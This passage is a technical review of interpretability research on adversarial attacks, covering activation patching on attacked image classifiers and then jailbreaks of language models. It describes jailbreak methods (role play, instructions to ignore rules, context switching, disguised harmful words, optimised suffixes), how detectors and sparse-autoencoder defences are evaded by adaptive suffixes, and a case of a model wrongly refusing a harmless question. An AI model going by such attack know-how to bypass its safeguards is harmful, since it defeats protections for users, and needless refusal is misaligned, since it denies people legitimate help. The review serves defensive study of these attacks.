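Patching in only one direction, either from the clean run into the attacked run or the reverse, can miss neurons that matter. Patching clean activity into the attacked run is also biased toward late neurons. A late neuron's clean activation was computed from clean inputs, so restoring it can repair damage that happened much earlier in the network.

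Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching a neuron to deleting it, because deletion removes everything the neuron carries, while patching changes only what differs between the two runs being compared. When those runs use an attacked image and its clean original, the difference is exactly what the attack caused.

### What a patch moves in a mixed neuron

A polysemantic neuron's activation can differ between the clean and adversarial runs because of several features. Patching the neuron changes all of them at once, so the effect can't be attributed to any one feature.

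Patching a shared neuron can mislead, as the fur-and-scales layer from earlier shows. The attack raised neuron 2 from 0.60 to 0.88, and restoring it to 0.60 fully repairs the prediction, for a patch effect of 1. But the rise of 0.28 was the sum of −0.36 from lost fur and +0.64 from added scales. The patch undoes both changes, so it doesn't show whether the attack worked by hiding the fur or by adding the scales.

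Neuron 1's activation is 0.80 in both runs, so patching it in either direction has no effect, although it supplies 0.48 of the scales signal on the attacked image. Activation patching can't detect a shared neuron whose meaning changes while its activation stays the same. Deleting neuron 1 shows that the later layer depends on it, but also makes the scales signal stronger than the fur signal on the clean image (0.48 against 0.36).

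Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) also argue, in general terms, in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a polysemantic neuron confounds the causal pathways of all the concepts it encodes, which makes intervention tests difficult.

Patching a connection instead of a neuron can help when concepts reach the neuron by different routes. In the earlier example, the neuron that receives input from whiskers and headlights had a total of 2.5 on both the clean and the attacked cat. Restoring only the headlights connection to its clean value lowers the total to 1.0, which reveals the new source of the activation. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) gives a related reason to study connections in vision models. It argues that sets of neurons show which information a network encodes, but not how the network routes it.

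### Patching along a direction

A more direct remedy is to patch the feature and leave the rest of the layer alone. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, the patch replaces only the part of the attacked activity that lies along $v$:

$$h_{\text{patched}} = h(x') + \left(v \cdot h(x) - v \cdot h(x')\right) v$$

This separates features cleanly if their directions are perpendicular. In the fur-and-scales layer, the directions overlap heavily, so patching fails even along the correct fur direction. Interference from scales had raised the fur readout from 1.00 to 1.17, so the patch lowers it back to 1.00 by removing more fur, which reduces fur's strength from 0.4 to 0.23. The scales readout is still larger, at 1.02.

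If we knew both directions and knew that the layer held no other features, we could solve for the true strengths and add back the missing 0.6 of fur. This restores the prediction, but barely (1.77 for fur against 1.76 for scales). We can't solve for the true strengths this way in a layer with more features than neurons.

A wrong direction can also appear to work. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows this with a network of three hidden neurons. For an input $x$, their activations are $(x, 0, x)$. The output is twice neuron 2 plus neuron 3, so it equals $x$, and the signal passes through neuron 3 alone. Neuron 1 varies with the input but has no outgoing connection, while neuron 2 could affect the output but is always zero.

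Suppose we patch from a run on an input of 3 into a run on an input of 1, along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which lies halfway between neurons 1 and 2. The activity changes from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output becomes 3. Patching neuron 3, which carries the signal, gives the same output. Neuron 1 sets the size of the patch, which then changes the output through neuron 2, although neither neuron normally passes the input on.

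In so small a network, the choice of the "real" direction is partly a matter of convention, because rotating the hidden layer can make the illusory direction play the part of neuron 3. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this, but they found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small, where such a rotation would have to mix separate parts of the model. They used a task in which the model reads about two people, for example that Mary and John went shopping and that "John gave a bottle of milk to", and should continue with "Mary". The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name:

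| What they patched | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| A whole MLP layer | −8% (the preference grew) |
| One direction in that layer, found by optimisation | 46.7% |
| The same direction without the part that cannot reach the output | 13.5% |
| One direction in the residual stream, found by optimisation | 140.7% |
| The same direction without the part that the check removes | 127.5% |

The MLP direction had a large effect even though patching the whole layer had almost none, and most of that effect disappeared when Makelov and colleagues removed the part with no influence of its own. The residual-stream direction passed the same check. (A reduction above 100% means that the model came to prefer the wrong name on average.)

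Experiments that patch SAE features between clean and attacked runs need the same check, because later layers may not use the directions the SAE learned.

The illusory patch also sets neuron 2 to 1, a value that no input to the toy network produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, found that common interventions often push a model's activity outside its natural range. This is harder to avoid when studying attacks, because the attacked activity may already be unnatural before the patch mixes it with clean activity.

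### A student experiment on GoogLeNet

*What Can Activation Patching Tell Us About Adversarial Examples?*, a 2024 project by Rathi and Yu for a Stanford computer-vision course, applies activation patching to attacked images most directly. They studied GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1) on 256 random ImageNet photographs. Ten steps of PGD towards randomly chosen classes reduced its accuracy from 74.2% to zero. For each image, they then patched the clean activation of every convolutional neuron into the attacked run, one at a time.

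In each image, one neuron stood out. Patching it repaired about 20 percentage points more of the damage than patching an average neuron. In one example, the best neuron had an effect of 0.208, while the mean was 0.002. But the best neuron differed from image to image:

| Set of 256 attacked images | Different neurons that came out on top |
|---|---|
| Different photographs, random target classes | 184 |
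| One photograph, 256 target classes | 54 |
| 256 photographs, one target class | 87 |

Rathi and Yu found no universal "adversarial neuron". Fixing either the photograph or the target class narrowed down which neuron was best but did not determine it, so the best neuron seems to depend on both.

They next searched for small circuits with a version of ACDC. This algorithm works backwards from the output and drops any neuron whose patch effect is below a threshold, here 0.1. Most circuits had just two or three neurons, and the largest had eleven. Patching a whole circuit repaired about 26% of the damage on average. In one case, it changed the prediction from "ox" back to "wooden spoon" with 99.8% confidence.

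Rathi and Yu conclude that the attack's effect is localised to a single neuron or a small circuit. Their results don't support so strong a claim, because patching the circuits undid only about a quarter of the damage on average. A patch effect of 0.26 changes the prediction only if the attacker's class was ahead by less than about a third of the true class's original lead. The rest of the damage could come from many neurons with small effects, which the 0.1 threshold would exclude.

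The significance test is also weak. It checks whether the largest of thousands of patch effects for each image is above zero on average, but the largest of so many values would nearly always be positive by chance. The contrast between 0.208 and 0.002 is better evidence that a few neurons stand out.

Nearly all the best neurons (254 of 256) were in layer 32 or later. Rathi and Yu infer that PGD exploits the later layers. The method alone could produce this result, since restoring a late neuron's clean activation also removes the effects on it of all the changes in earlier layers. If the attack makes small changes to many early neurons, restoring one of them will do very little.

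In the last experiment, they adjusted each attacked image until its best neuron had nearly its clean activation, changing the image as little as possible. GoogLeNet then classified 21.9% of the images correctly. This is a striking recovery from matching one neuron, but the experiment needs a control that matches a randomly chosen neuron to its clean activation instead. That would show how much of the recovery comes from the attack being easily disrupted by small changes to the image.

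The project is student work on one network and 256 images, so it is best treated as a pilot. It only patched clean activity into attacked runs, so it would miss any neuron that behaves like neuron 1. It also didn't examine what the best neurons respond to, so it doesn't show whether they are polysemantic. Repeating it with attacked activity patched into clean runs, and using PURE to label the best neurons, would test for shared pathways much more directly.

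### Ranking neurons by difference times gradient

Patching every neuron separately is expensive because each patch needs its own run. For a prompt of 1,024 tokens, the language model Chinchilla has 2.7 billion neuron activations to test, according to Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*. They study a shortcut called attribution patching, which estimates the effect of copying an attacked activation into the clean run:

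$$\text{estimated effect of neuron } i = \left(h_i(x') - h_i(x)\right) \frac{\partial D}{\partial h_i}$$

The first factor is how much the attack changed the neuron's activation, and the second is how sensitive the output is to that neuron on the clean run. Two forward passes and one backward pass give the estimates for all neurons at once. A neuron ranks highly only if both factors are large, so the method filters out neurons that change without affecting the output. It also gives neuron 1 a score of exactly zero, as the full patch does.

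The estimate assumes that the output changes linearly with the activation. Suppose a neuron feeds a ReLU whose input is −0.5 on the clean image. The gradient there is zero, so the estimated effect through that ReLU is also zero, even if the attacked activation would raise the input to 2. Kramár and colleagues found the same kind of error in attention, which language models use to move information between positions in the text.

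Kramár and colleagues also found that the gradient estimate can be wrong when a component's effects nearly cancel. Suppose a component raises the output directly by 1.0 and lowers it through later layers by 0.9, for a true effect of 0.1. If the gradient overstates the indirect part by 10%, the estimate is 0.01, a tenth of the true value. They therefore recommend ranking components by the estimate and then checking the top candidates by real patching. This removes false alarms but doesn't recover components that the ranking missed.

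*When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) measured the errors of attribution patching for 14 combinations of language model and task. For the five most important components, the average error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. One attention head in GPT-2 ranked 7th by real patching but 27th by the estimate. Adding a second-order term, which accounts for how the gradient changes along the patch, moved it up to 12th.

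For GPT-2 on the name task, this correction reduced the average error from 18% to 12%, or to 3% when Zhang and Wang split the patch into five steps. With Pythia-410M, a single correction overshot because the change in activity was too large, and the error rose from 22% to 47%. An attack could cause the same problem, because it changes the pixels only slightly but the change in activity can be large by the last layers, where the best neurons in GoogLeNet were.

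The ranking's reliability depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) tested it on models that control robots from images and instructions, and in one of them found no significant correlation (0.09) between estimated and true effects. For GPT-2, *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) reports that four components accounted for 80% of the error, so a small number of real patches could correct much of the ranking.

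### Backup components

Even an exact intervention can understate a component's importance if another component takes over its function. The best-known case is the circuit for the name task in GPT-2 Small, where three attention heads, the "name movers", are largely responsible for writing the correct name to the output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing all three changes the correct name's lead over the other name by only 0.28, from an original 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the name movers and the backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

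Ranking by difference times gradient can't reliably find such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect as a component that does nothing. Their method first removes the main components, then ranks the others by how much the effect of removing each one has grown. It separated the known backups from other heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best ranking based on the intact model. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the method finds the backups of a particular circuit and not just heads that react to any damage.

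A rival account says that the backups were never dormant. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, varied a signal gradually instead of deleting it. Let $\lambda$ be 1 when the signal is intact, 0 when it is gone and −1 when it is reversed. They found that a later component's contribution to the output roughly follows a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

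Suppose a main component contributes 3 to the correct answer, and a later one has $\gamma = -1$ and no contribution of its own. While the signal is intact, the later component subtracts 1. Removing the main component takes away 3 but also stops the later one from subtracting 1, so the total falls by only 2. The later component seems to compensate for the removal, although it follows the same rule throughout.

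In four language models that judged statements true or false, 68 of 81 directions had a reliable slope, and 52 of those slopes were negative. The fitted lines also predicted the results at intermediate doses that were left out of the fit. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because they promote or suppress words for truth and falsity, so these proportions may not hold for other directions. In GPT-2's name circuit, seven of the ten heads they could test followed the rule, all with negative slopes.

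If they are right, a head that opposes the main signal is already active before any removal, and a single deletion can't distinguish it from a true reserve. Removing the signal gradually can, because a reserve's activity should stay flat until the signal is nearly gone and then rise.

On both accounts, a defence that deletes the neurons an attack uses may fail, because other components could keep the attacker's class ahead, either by taking over or by no longer suppressing it. Khakzar and colleagues had found a similar effect in image networks, where removing some neurons activated others that had been silent. An attack may therefore have used a neuron even if deleting it changes little.

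### Circuit size in a robust language model

If a robust model has less overlap between features, its circuits might also be smaller and easier to isolate. Elimadi (2026), in *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way*, tested this on the name task. Elimadi continued training GPT-2 Small to produce one standard version and six adversarial versions, all on the same billion tokens in the same order. The adversarial versions also trained against ten-step PGD. Since a word can't change by a small amount, the attack altered the vectors that represent the tokens inside the model.

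Four adversarial versions passed a check that they were robust to more than weak attacks, and Elimadi used the most robust one for the main comparison. An attack raised that model's loss by 0.36, compared with 1.64 for the standard model. Both models got more than 99% of the name prompts right, so a difference in circuit size can't simply reflect a difference in skill.

The robust model's features were cleaner by two measures. An SAE reconstructed its activity with 2.65% less error than the standard model's. At the task-relevant positions in the prompt, 1,196 SAE features were active in the robust model, 26% fewer than the 1,612 in the standard one.

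To measure circuits, Elimadi ranked all 32,491 connections between the model's attention heads and MLP layers by a gradient-based estimate of their effect. The test keeps the top $k$ connections at their values for the original prompt and sets all the others to their values for a prompt with the two names swapped. If $Y$ is the correct name's lead over the other name, the faithfulness of the circuit is

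$$F(k) = \frac{Y(\text{circuit}_k) - Y(\text{swapped})}{Y(\text{original}) - Y(\text{swapped})}$$

This has the same form as the patch effect. A value of 1 means that the $k$ connections reproduce the model's full preference for the correct name. Elimadi tried 16 values of $k$ and recorded the first to reach each level:

| Faithfulness | Connections, standard model | Connections, robust model |
|---|---|---|
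| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

Elimadi counts a set of connections as a circuit only at 85% or above, so the standard model's lead at 70% applies to partial subgraphs, not full circuits. The ties are also approximate, because Elimadi tested no value of $k$ between 512 and 1,000.

Cleaner features therefore don't guarantee a smaller circuit. The robust model had 26% fewer active features throughout the comparison, but it needed more connections, as many or far fewer depending on how faithful the circuit had to be. Across the adversarial versions, the number of active features fell as robustness rose, while the number of connections needed for 85% faithfulness was 1,000 in all but one.

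The large gaps at high faithfulness thresholds need careful interpretation. With 1,000 connections, faithfulness was 87% in the standard model and 91% in the robust one. The standard model's faithfulness then rises very slowly as connections are added, so this small difference produces the fourfold gap at 90%. The robust model reached 97% with 2,000 connections but fell back to 92% with 4,000. If a circuit had to stay above 95% as it grew, the robust model would need 8,000 connections and the standard one 16,000, a twofold gap instead of an eightfold one.

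All four qualifying robust models needed fewer connections than the standard model at 90% and 95%, and so did a robust model trained on a second collection of text. But the four were all compared with the same standard model, and Elimadi didn't measure how much the result varies between standard training runs or samples of prompts.

The ranking could also favour the robust model. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) found that a simpler gradient-based score explained only 27% of the variance in the true effects of connections. Elimadi used a better version that averages gradients over five steps. Even so, if adversarial training makes a model respond more smoothly, the estimates will be more accurate for that model, and the search will find a smaller circuit in it even if the two models' true circuits are the same size. Elimadi looked for backups with Gong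 and colleagues' method, but only in sets of 10 to 14 components, which were far below 85% faithfulness.

Elimadi attacked the models during training and to check their robustness, but the models use the circuits in this experiment to complete ordinary sentences with names, and none of these circuits carries an attack. To find the connections that an attack uses, one would replace the name-swapped prompt in the formula with an attacked version of the original prompt, then count the connections that account for the damage in each model.

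## Language models: comparing ordinary prompts with jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a language model to do what its safety training should make it refuse. Researchers can compare an attacked photograph with the original neuron by neuron because the two are nearly identical, but a jailbreak usually differs from an ordinary prompt in subject, wording and length. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) distinguishes wrapper attacks, which place a harmful request inside a template, from rewriting attacks, which paraphrase it. Both start from a harmful request that the model would refuse if asked plainly.

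That refused request is a third case to compare with the other two, and a jailbreak that fails is a fourth:

| Prompt | Harmful subject | Attack framing | Model complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | No | No | Yes |
| Plain harmful request | Yes | No | No |
| Failed jailbreak | Yes | Yes | No |
| Successful jailbreak | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose a harmful subject adds $a$ to some measurement of the model's activity, the attack's framing adds $b$, and compliance adds $c$. A successful jailbreak then differs from an ordinary prompt by $a + b$. The effect of compliance cancels out because the model complies with both, so this comparison can't show why the attack worked. A successful jailbreak differs from the plain harmful request by $b + c$, and from a failed jailbreak with the same subject and framing by $c$ alone. Real effects won't be exactly additive, but many studies of jailbreaks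 draw conclusions about $c$ from measurements of $a + b$.

Research comparing jailbreaks with harmful requests suggests that some safety-related activity weakens under jailbreaks. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (2026) reports, in its review of earlier work, that SAE features that mediate refusal are less active under jailbreaks and that successful jailbreaks reduce a prompt's projection onto a "harmfulness" direction. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Rimsky (2024) found that a direction extracted from one class of jailbreaks could make other classes less effective. They take this as a sign that different attacks may work through similar internal mechanisms.

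### Two refusals with different causes

An attribution graph maps how a model produces one word of its output on one prompt. The nodes are learned features, and the connections show how much each feature contributes to others. The features usually come from transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input instead of reconstructing the activity they receive. Error nodes stand for whatever the transcoders miss, and they have no interpretation.

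Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used such graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one case, they compared a plain request for bomb-making instructions, which the model refused, with a jailbreak that disguised the word "bomb" and got a partly compliant answer. The model complied while it detected only that the request was about a bomb, and began to refuse once it detected that the request was about making one. Until then, the pressure to finish a grammatical sentence had helped keep it complying.

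Chen and Lindsey (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, then traced a failed jailbreak that disguised the same word in another way. They expected it to fall between the other two prompts. Its graph at first looked similar to that of the plain request, with features for bombs and weapons activating features for harmful requests, which activated features for refusal. But they found no features specific to making a bomb, although these had driven the refusal of the plain request.

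If those features played no part, the model should refuse even when the request isn't about making a bomb. Chen and Lindsey tested this by changing the request to a harmless one about detecting bombs. The model still refused, and its answer wrongly implied that the user had asked how to make one. It answered the same question when they asked it plainly or with the disguise from the more successful jailbreak. The failed disguise therefore made the model more likely to refuse, whatever the question.

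A map that showed only features for bombs, harmful requests and refusal would make the plain request and the failed jailbreak look alike, even though the two refusals had different causes. The graph didn't show what caused the model to refuse the jailbreak. When Chen and Lindsey traced the harmful-request features backwards, they mostly reached error nodes. One bomb feature did feed into the harmful-request features, but it was even more active on a harmless question that the model answered.

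Chen and Lindsey also warn that the example texts they published for some features are misleading. The examples for one feature came from too narrow a dataset, which makes the feature look specific to making bombs. In further tests, a username containing the word "bomb" activated it more strongly than a question about making one (115% against 89% of the highest activation among the examples). They present all their results as preliminary, and they tested only a handful of prompts on one model. Still, by including harmless prompts in attack framing, they separate the effect of the framing from that of the subject, which few larger studies do.

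### Graphs of 30 attacks on Llama 2

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026) compared graphs on a larger scale. They paired 30 harmless prompts with 30 attacks on Llama-2-7B-chat, a safety-trained model. The attacks included role play, instructions to ignore the rules, and context switching, which leads from a harmless topic to a harmful one. Four of the 30 attacks succeeded.

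Wagle and colleagues matched the features in each pair of graphs and counted those that weakened or appeared under attack. They also measured "path rerouting". The strength $A$ of a path is the product of the weights along it, and its rerouting is the relative change

$$R = \frac{|A_{\text{attack}} - A_{\text{clean}}|}{A_{\text{clean}}}$$

averaged over the 20 strongest paths in the clean graph. A path whose strength falls from 2 to 1 has a rerouting of 0.5. The table shows how each measure correlated with the success of the attack, first using the model's first six layers and then its first sixteen:

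| Measure | Correlation, 6 layers | Correlation, 16 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall difference between the graphs | 0.21 | −0.12 |
| Features that weakened | −0.13 | −0.18 |
| Features that appeared | 0.16 | −0.11 |
| Path rerouting | 0.46 | 0.21 |

Only the 0.46 was statistically significant (p = 0.010). Wagle and colleagues conclude that successful jailbreaks bypass the safety mechanisms instead of switching them off. Their comparison can't show that the mechanisms stay on, because they count a feature as weakened only if it was active on the harmless prompt, and a harmless question about cooking is unlikely to activate refusal features. Testing whether a jailbreak suppresses those features requires comparing it with the plain harmful request.

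The evidence for rerouting is also fragile, since the correlation lost its significance when Wagle and colleagues added layers to the analysis. They blame poor transcoders in the added layers, but the two worst transcoders were already in the first analysis, where they explained only 21% and 44% of the variance in their layers. The reconstructed model also depended heavily on its error nodes. Removing them raised the divergence between its predictions and the original model's from 0.0014 to 47, so much of what an attack changes could be in nodes that nobody can interpret.

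Among eleven attacks that moved from a harmless topic to a harmful one, the four that succeeded had rerouting scores of 0.88 or more, and the seven that failed had scores of 0.67 or less. Two of these attacks sought the same kind of harmful information, but one succeeded with a score of 1.49 and the other failed with 0.63, so the harmful subject doesn't fully explain the scores. However, Wagle and colleagues added one of the successes to this group by hand after their automatic sorting had put it elsewhere, and they chose the cut-off score using the same eleven prompts.

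The same analysis on 500 new pairs, in which the harmless and attack prompts had unrelated topics, produced graphs with almost nothing in common. Rerouting was exactly zero for every pair because there were no shared paths to compare. This result doesn't explain how the attacks work, but it shows how easily a difference in topic can obscure other differences between prompts.

In one failed attack, Wagle and colleagues took a request for a recipe and added an instruction to override the rules. The number of features in the graph fell from 90 to 33. About 20 features vanished from the last seven layers, and they think these belonged to the recipe task, not to safety. In the last three layers, 21 new features appeared. Much of the difference between the two graphs may therefore come from the model switching from the recipe task to refusing.

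For each of the four successful attacks, Wagle and colleagues switched off the three features that had appeared most strongly. This never restored the refusal, although the paper's abstract says such interventions make the model more robust. They infer that the attacks are spread over many features. That may be right, but the three features made up only about 15% of the newly appeared activation, and strong activation doesn't guarantee a strong effect on the output.

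### Removing a circuit for compliance

Mehrbod, Knyazev and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Discovery Helps Detect LLM Jailbreaking*, looked for the connections that produce a compliant answer in the same Llama model. Their attacks add an optimised suffix to the end of a harmful request. They used 100 such prompts to learn a mask that switches off as many connections as possible while preserving the affirmative opening of the model's answer. The resulting circuit had about 80,000 connections, 5% of the model's 1.6 million.

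They then removed the circuit while the model generated its first token, and let the intact model write the rest. The table shows how often the model refused, on a set of prompts about hacking and theft and on a broader set of harmful prompts:

| First token from | Refusals, hacking and theft | Refusals, broader set |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 28% | 30% |
| Model without the circuit, learned from one answer token | 36% | 54% |
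| Model without the circuit, learned from three answer tokens | 48% | 80% |

Removing the circuit clearly had a larger effect than replacing the first token at random. But this replacement also led to refusals in almost a third of cases, so these attacks depend heavily on how the answer begins. The model without the circuit nearly always collapsed to the same repetitive output. A model damaged in some other way might do so too, so a stricter control would remove 80,000 random connections.

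Mehrbod and colleagues didn't run their experiment on ordinary prompts, so it doesn't test a detector, despite the paper's title. The circuit may be the one the model uses to agree to any request. If so, ordinary prompts would use it too, and removing it would also disrupt harmless answers. The most important components attended to the system prompt, the request and the suffix at once, which suggests that the attack acts through components that also process the rest of the prompt.

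### Detecting jailbreaks from internal activity

A detector only needs activity that differs between two sets of prompts, so it can work even if no one knows what the features mean. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, collected the activity of eight models on harmless prompts and jailbreaks, most of which used role play or told the model to ignore its rules. They arranged each layer's activity in a three-dimensional array (prompts, positions in the text and neurons) and approximated it as a sum of 20 patterns. They then trained a simple classifier on how strongly each pattern appeared in each prompt's activity.

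The classifier separated the two sets well in all eight models, often from the early layers on. Three were base models, which have no safety training and so no refusals for a jailbreak to bypass. In those models, the classifier must be picking up something else, most likely the subject or style of the prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis caution that a layer that separates the prompts well doesn't necessarily cause the jailbreak. They report no comparison with harmless prompts on similar topics or with plainly worded harmful requests.

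They also used the classifier to intervene in a Llama model with deliberately disabled safety training. The model skipped any layer where the classifier gave a jailbreak probability above 70%. This stopped 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left 94 of 100 harmless answers intact. However, garbled text counted as a successful defence, and the model skipped layers mainly on prompts the classifier had flagged. The skipping could therefore be stopping jailbreaks just by breaking the model on prompts in a typical jailbreak style. Forcing the model to skip the same layers on harmless prompts would show how much damage the skipping does by itself.

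### Harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones

Nikolenko, Papucci and colleagues (2026), in *What Intermediate Layers Know*, tested a detector on harmless prompts that look harmful. At each position in a prompt, they applied the model's final output step to the activity of an intermediate layer to get a rough prediction of the next token. They calculated the entropy of each prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and counted how often the entropy moved in the direction typical of harmful prompts, which was down for Llama and Qwen and up for Gemma.

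They first compared the harmful prompts with routine requests to an assistant, and then with harmless prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark whose harmless prompts deliberately resemble its harmful ones. The table gives the average AUC, where 0.5 is guessing:

| Model | Routine harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.94 | 0.35 |
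| Gemma-7B | 0.76 | 0.44 |

The detector did worse than guessing on the second comparison. It tended to rate the harmless prompts as more suspicious than the harmful ones, so it had not been measuring harmfulness in the first comparison. Almost any measure that reflects subject matter will separate prompts about holidays and homework from prompts about weapons and fraud. Part of the apparent difference between clean and attacked activity is therefore a difference in subject matter.

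Subject is one possible cause. Nikolenko and colleagues also blame similar phrasing, and prompt length could matter too. In Llama, the highest entropy anywhere in the prompt, measured at the first layer, separated routine from harmful prompts with an AUC of 0.93. A longer prompt has more chances to reach a high value, and the first layer has done little processing of the text. Some of the look-alike prompts, including one with a phishing theme, are hard to call harmless, so a perfect score might not be desirable.

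The harmful prompts in this experiment were plain requests rather than jailbreaks, and nobody checked whether the models would have answered them. The experiment is therefore mostly about $a$, the effect of the subject. The drop doesn't prove that other jailbreak detectors would fail in the same way, but testing a detector only against routine prompts gives no reason to think it would avoid this failure. A full test would also include harmless requests in jailbreak framing, like the ones Chen and Lindsey used.

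### Inserting a sparse autoencoder

In *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026) made an SAE part of the model instead of using it to describe the model. They replaced the activity at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, so later layers received only what the SAE had kept. If attacks rely on many weak, overlapping changes, a sparse reconstruction might filter them out.

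They tested six Gemma, Llama and Mistral models on about 218 harmful requests each. The attack appended a suffix optimised with the model's gradients, either for the original model or for the version with the SAE. These are the average shares of prompts that produced a harmful answer:

| Prompt | Original model | Model with SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful request | 30.9% | 16.0% |
| With suffix built for the original model | 59.4% | 17.5% |
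| With suffix built for the model with the SAE | 26.8% | 23.2% |

Suffixes built for the original model nearly doubled its harmful answers but had almost no effect once the SAE was in place. Attackers who knew about the SAE did better. In Gemma-2 9B, suffixes built for the SAE version raised its harmful answers from 1.8% to 38.1%. (The results for a second attack, which searches without gradients, are hard to interpret, because the original models gave fewer harmful answers with its suffixes than without them.)

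Saiyed and colleagues then varied how many SAE features could be active. They tested suffixes built for the original Gemma-2 9B, where 77.3% succeeded, on versions with different SAEs:

| Average number of active SAE features (L0) | Attacks that transferred |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

Stronger sparsity blocked more attacks. The effect was in the same direction but tiny in a Llama model, where the share of attacks that transferred rose from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256, or from about one prompt to five. The SAE's position also mattered. In Gemma, 0.9% of attacks transferred with an SAE at layer 5, compared with 51.4% at layer 35.

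The trend with sparsity could mean that the SAE untangles overlapping features and discards the interference, or merely that it damages the model. A sparser SAE usually loses more information, and a model that can no longer follow a request properly will give fewer harmful answers. Damage could also explain why the SAE nearly halved harmful answers to plain requests, which contain no attack to filter out. But the loss of information can't explain all the results, since harmful answers to plain requests rose from 18.8% to 26.1% in the Llama 8B model.

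Optimised suffixes are also fragile. When Saiyed and colleagues tried them on a different original model, the median success rate was only 8.75%. Inserting an SAE may block an attack for much the same reason as switching models, because the suffix no longer fits the exact computation it was built for. In the toy networks, attacks transferred when two networks had similar angles between their class directions, but nobody has measured whether the SAE changes such angles in the language models. Gong, Lai and Song (2025) found in *Probing the Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Polysemantic Interventions* that patterns of polysemantic overlap shared by two small models carry over to two larger ones, so some overlap seems to be common to different language models.

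Saiyed and colleagues also argue that attacks converge on a shared set of SAE features. They measured the overlap between two texts as the number of top features the texts share, divided by the number that appear in either. The average overlap was 0.36 between two attack suffixes and 0.09 between a suffix and a random text. But the overlap between two random texts was 0.33, according to a table in the appendix. Attack suffixes are clearly different from random texts, but hardly more similar to each other than random texts are.

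The experiment lacks a control that loses as much information as the SAE without separating features. One could add noise, or insert an SAE with fixed random directions, and adjust either one until its reconstruction error matches the original SAE's. If transfer fell just as much, feature separation would not be needed to explain the result.
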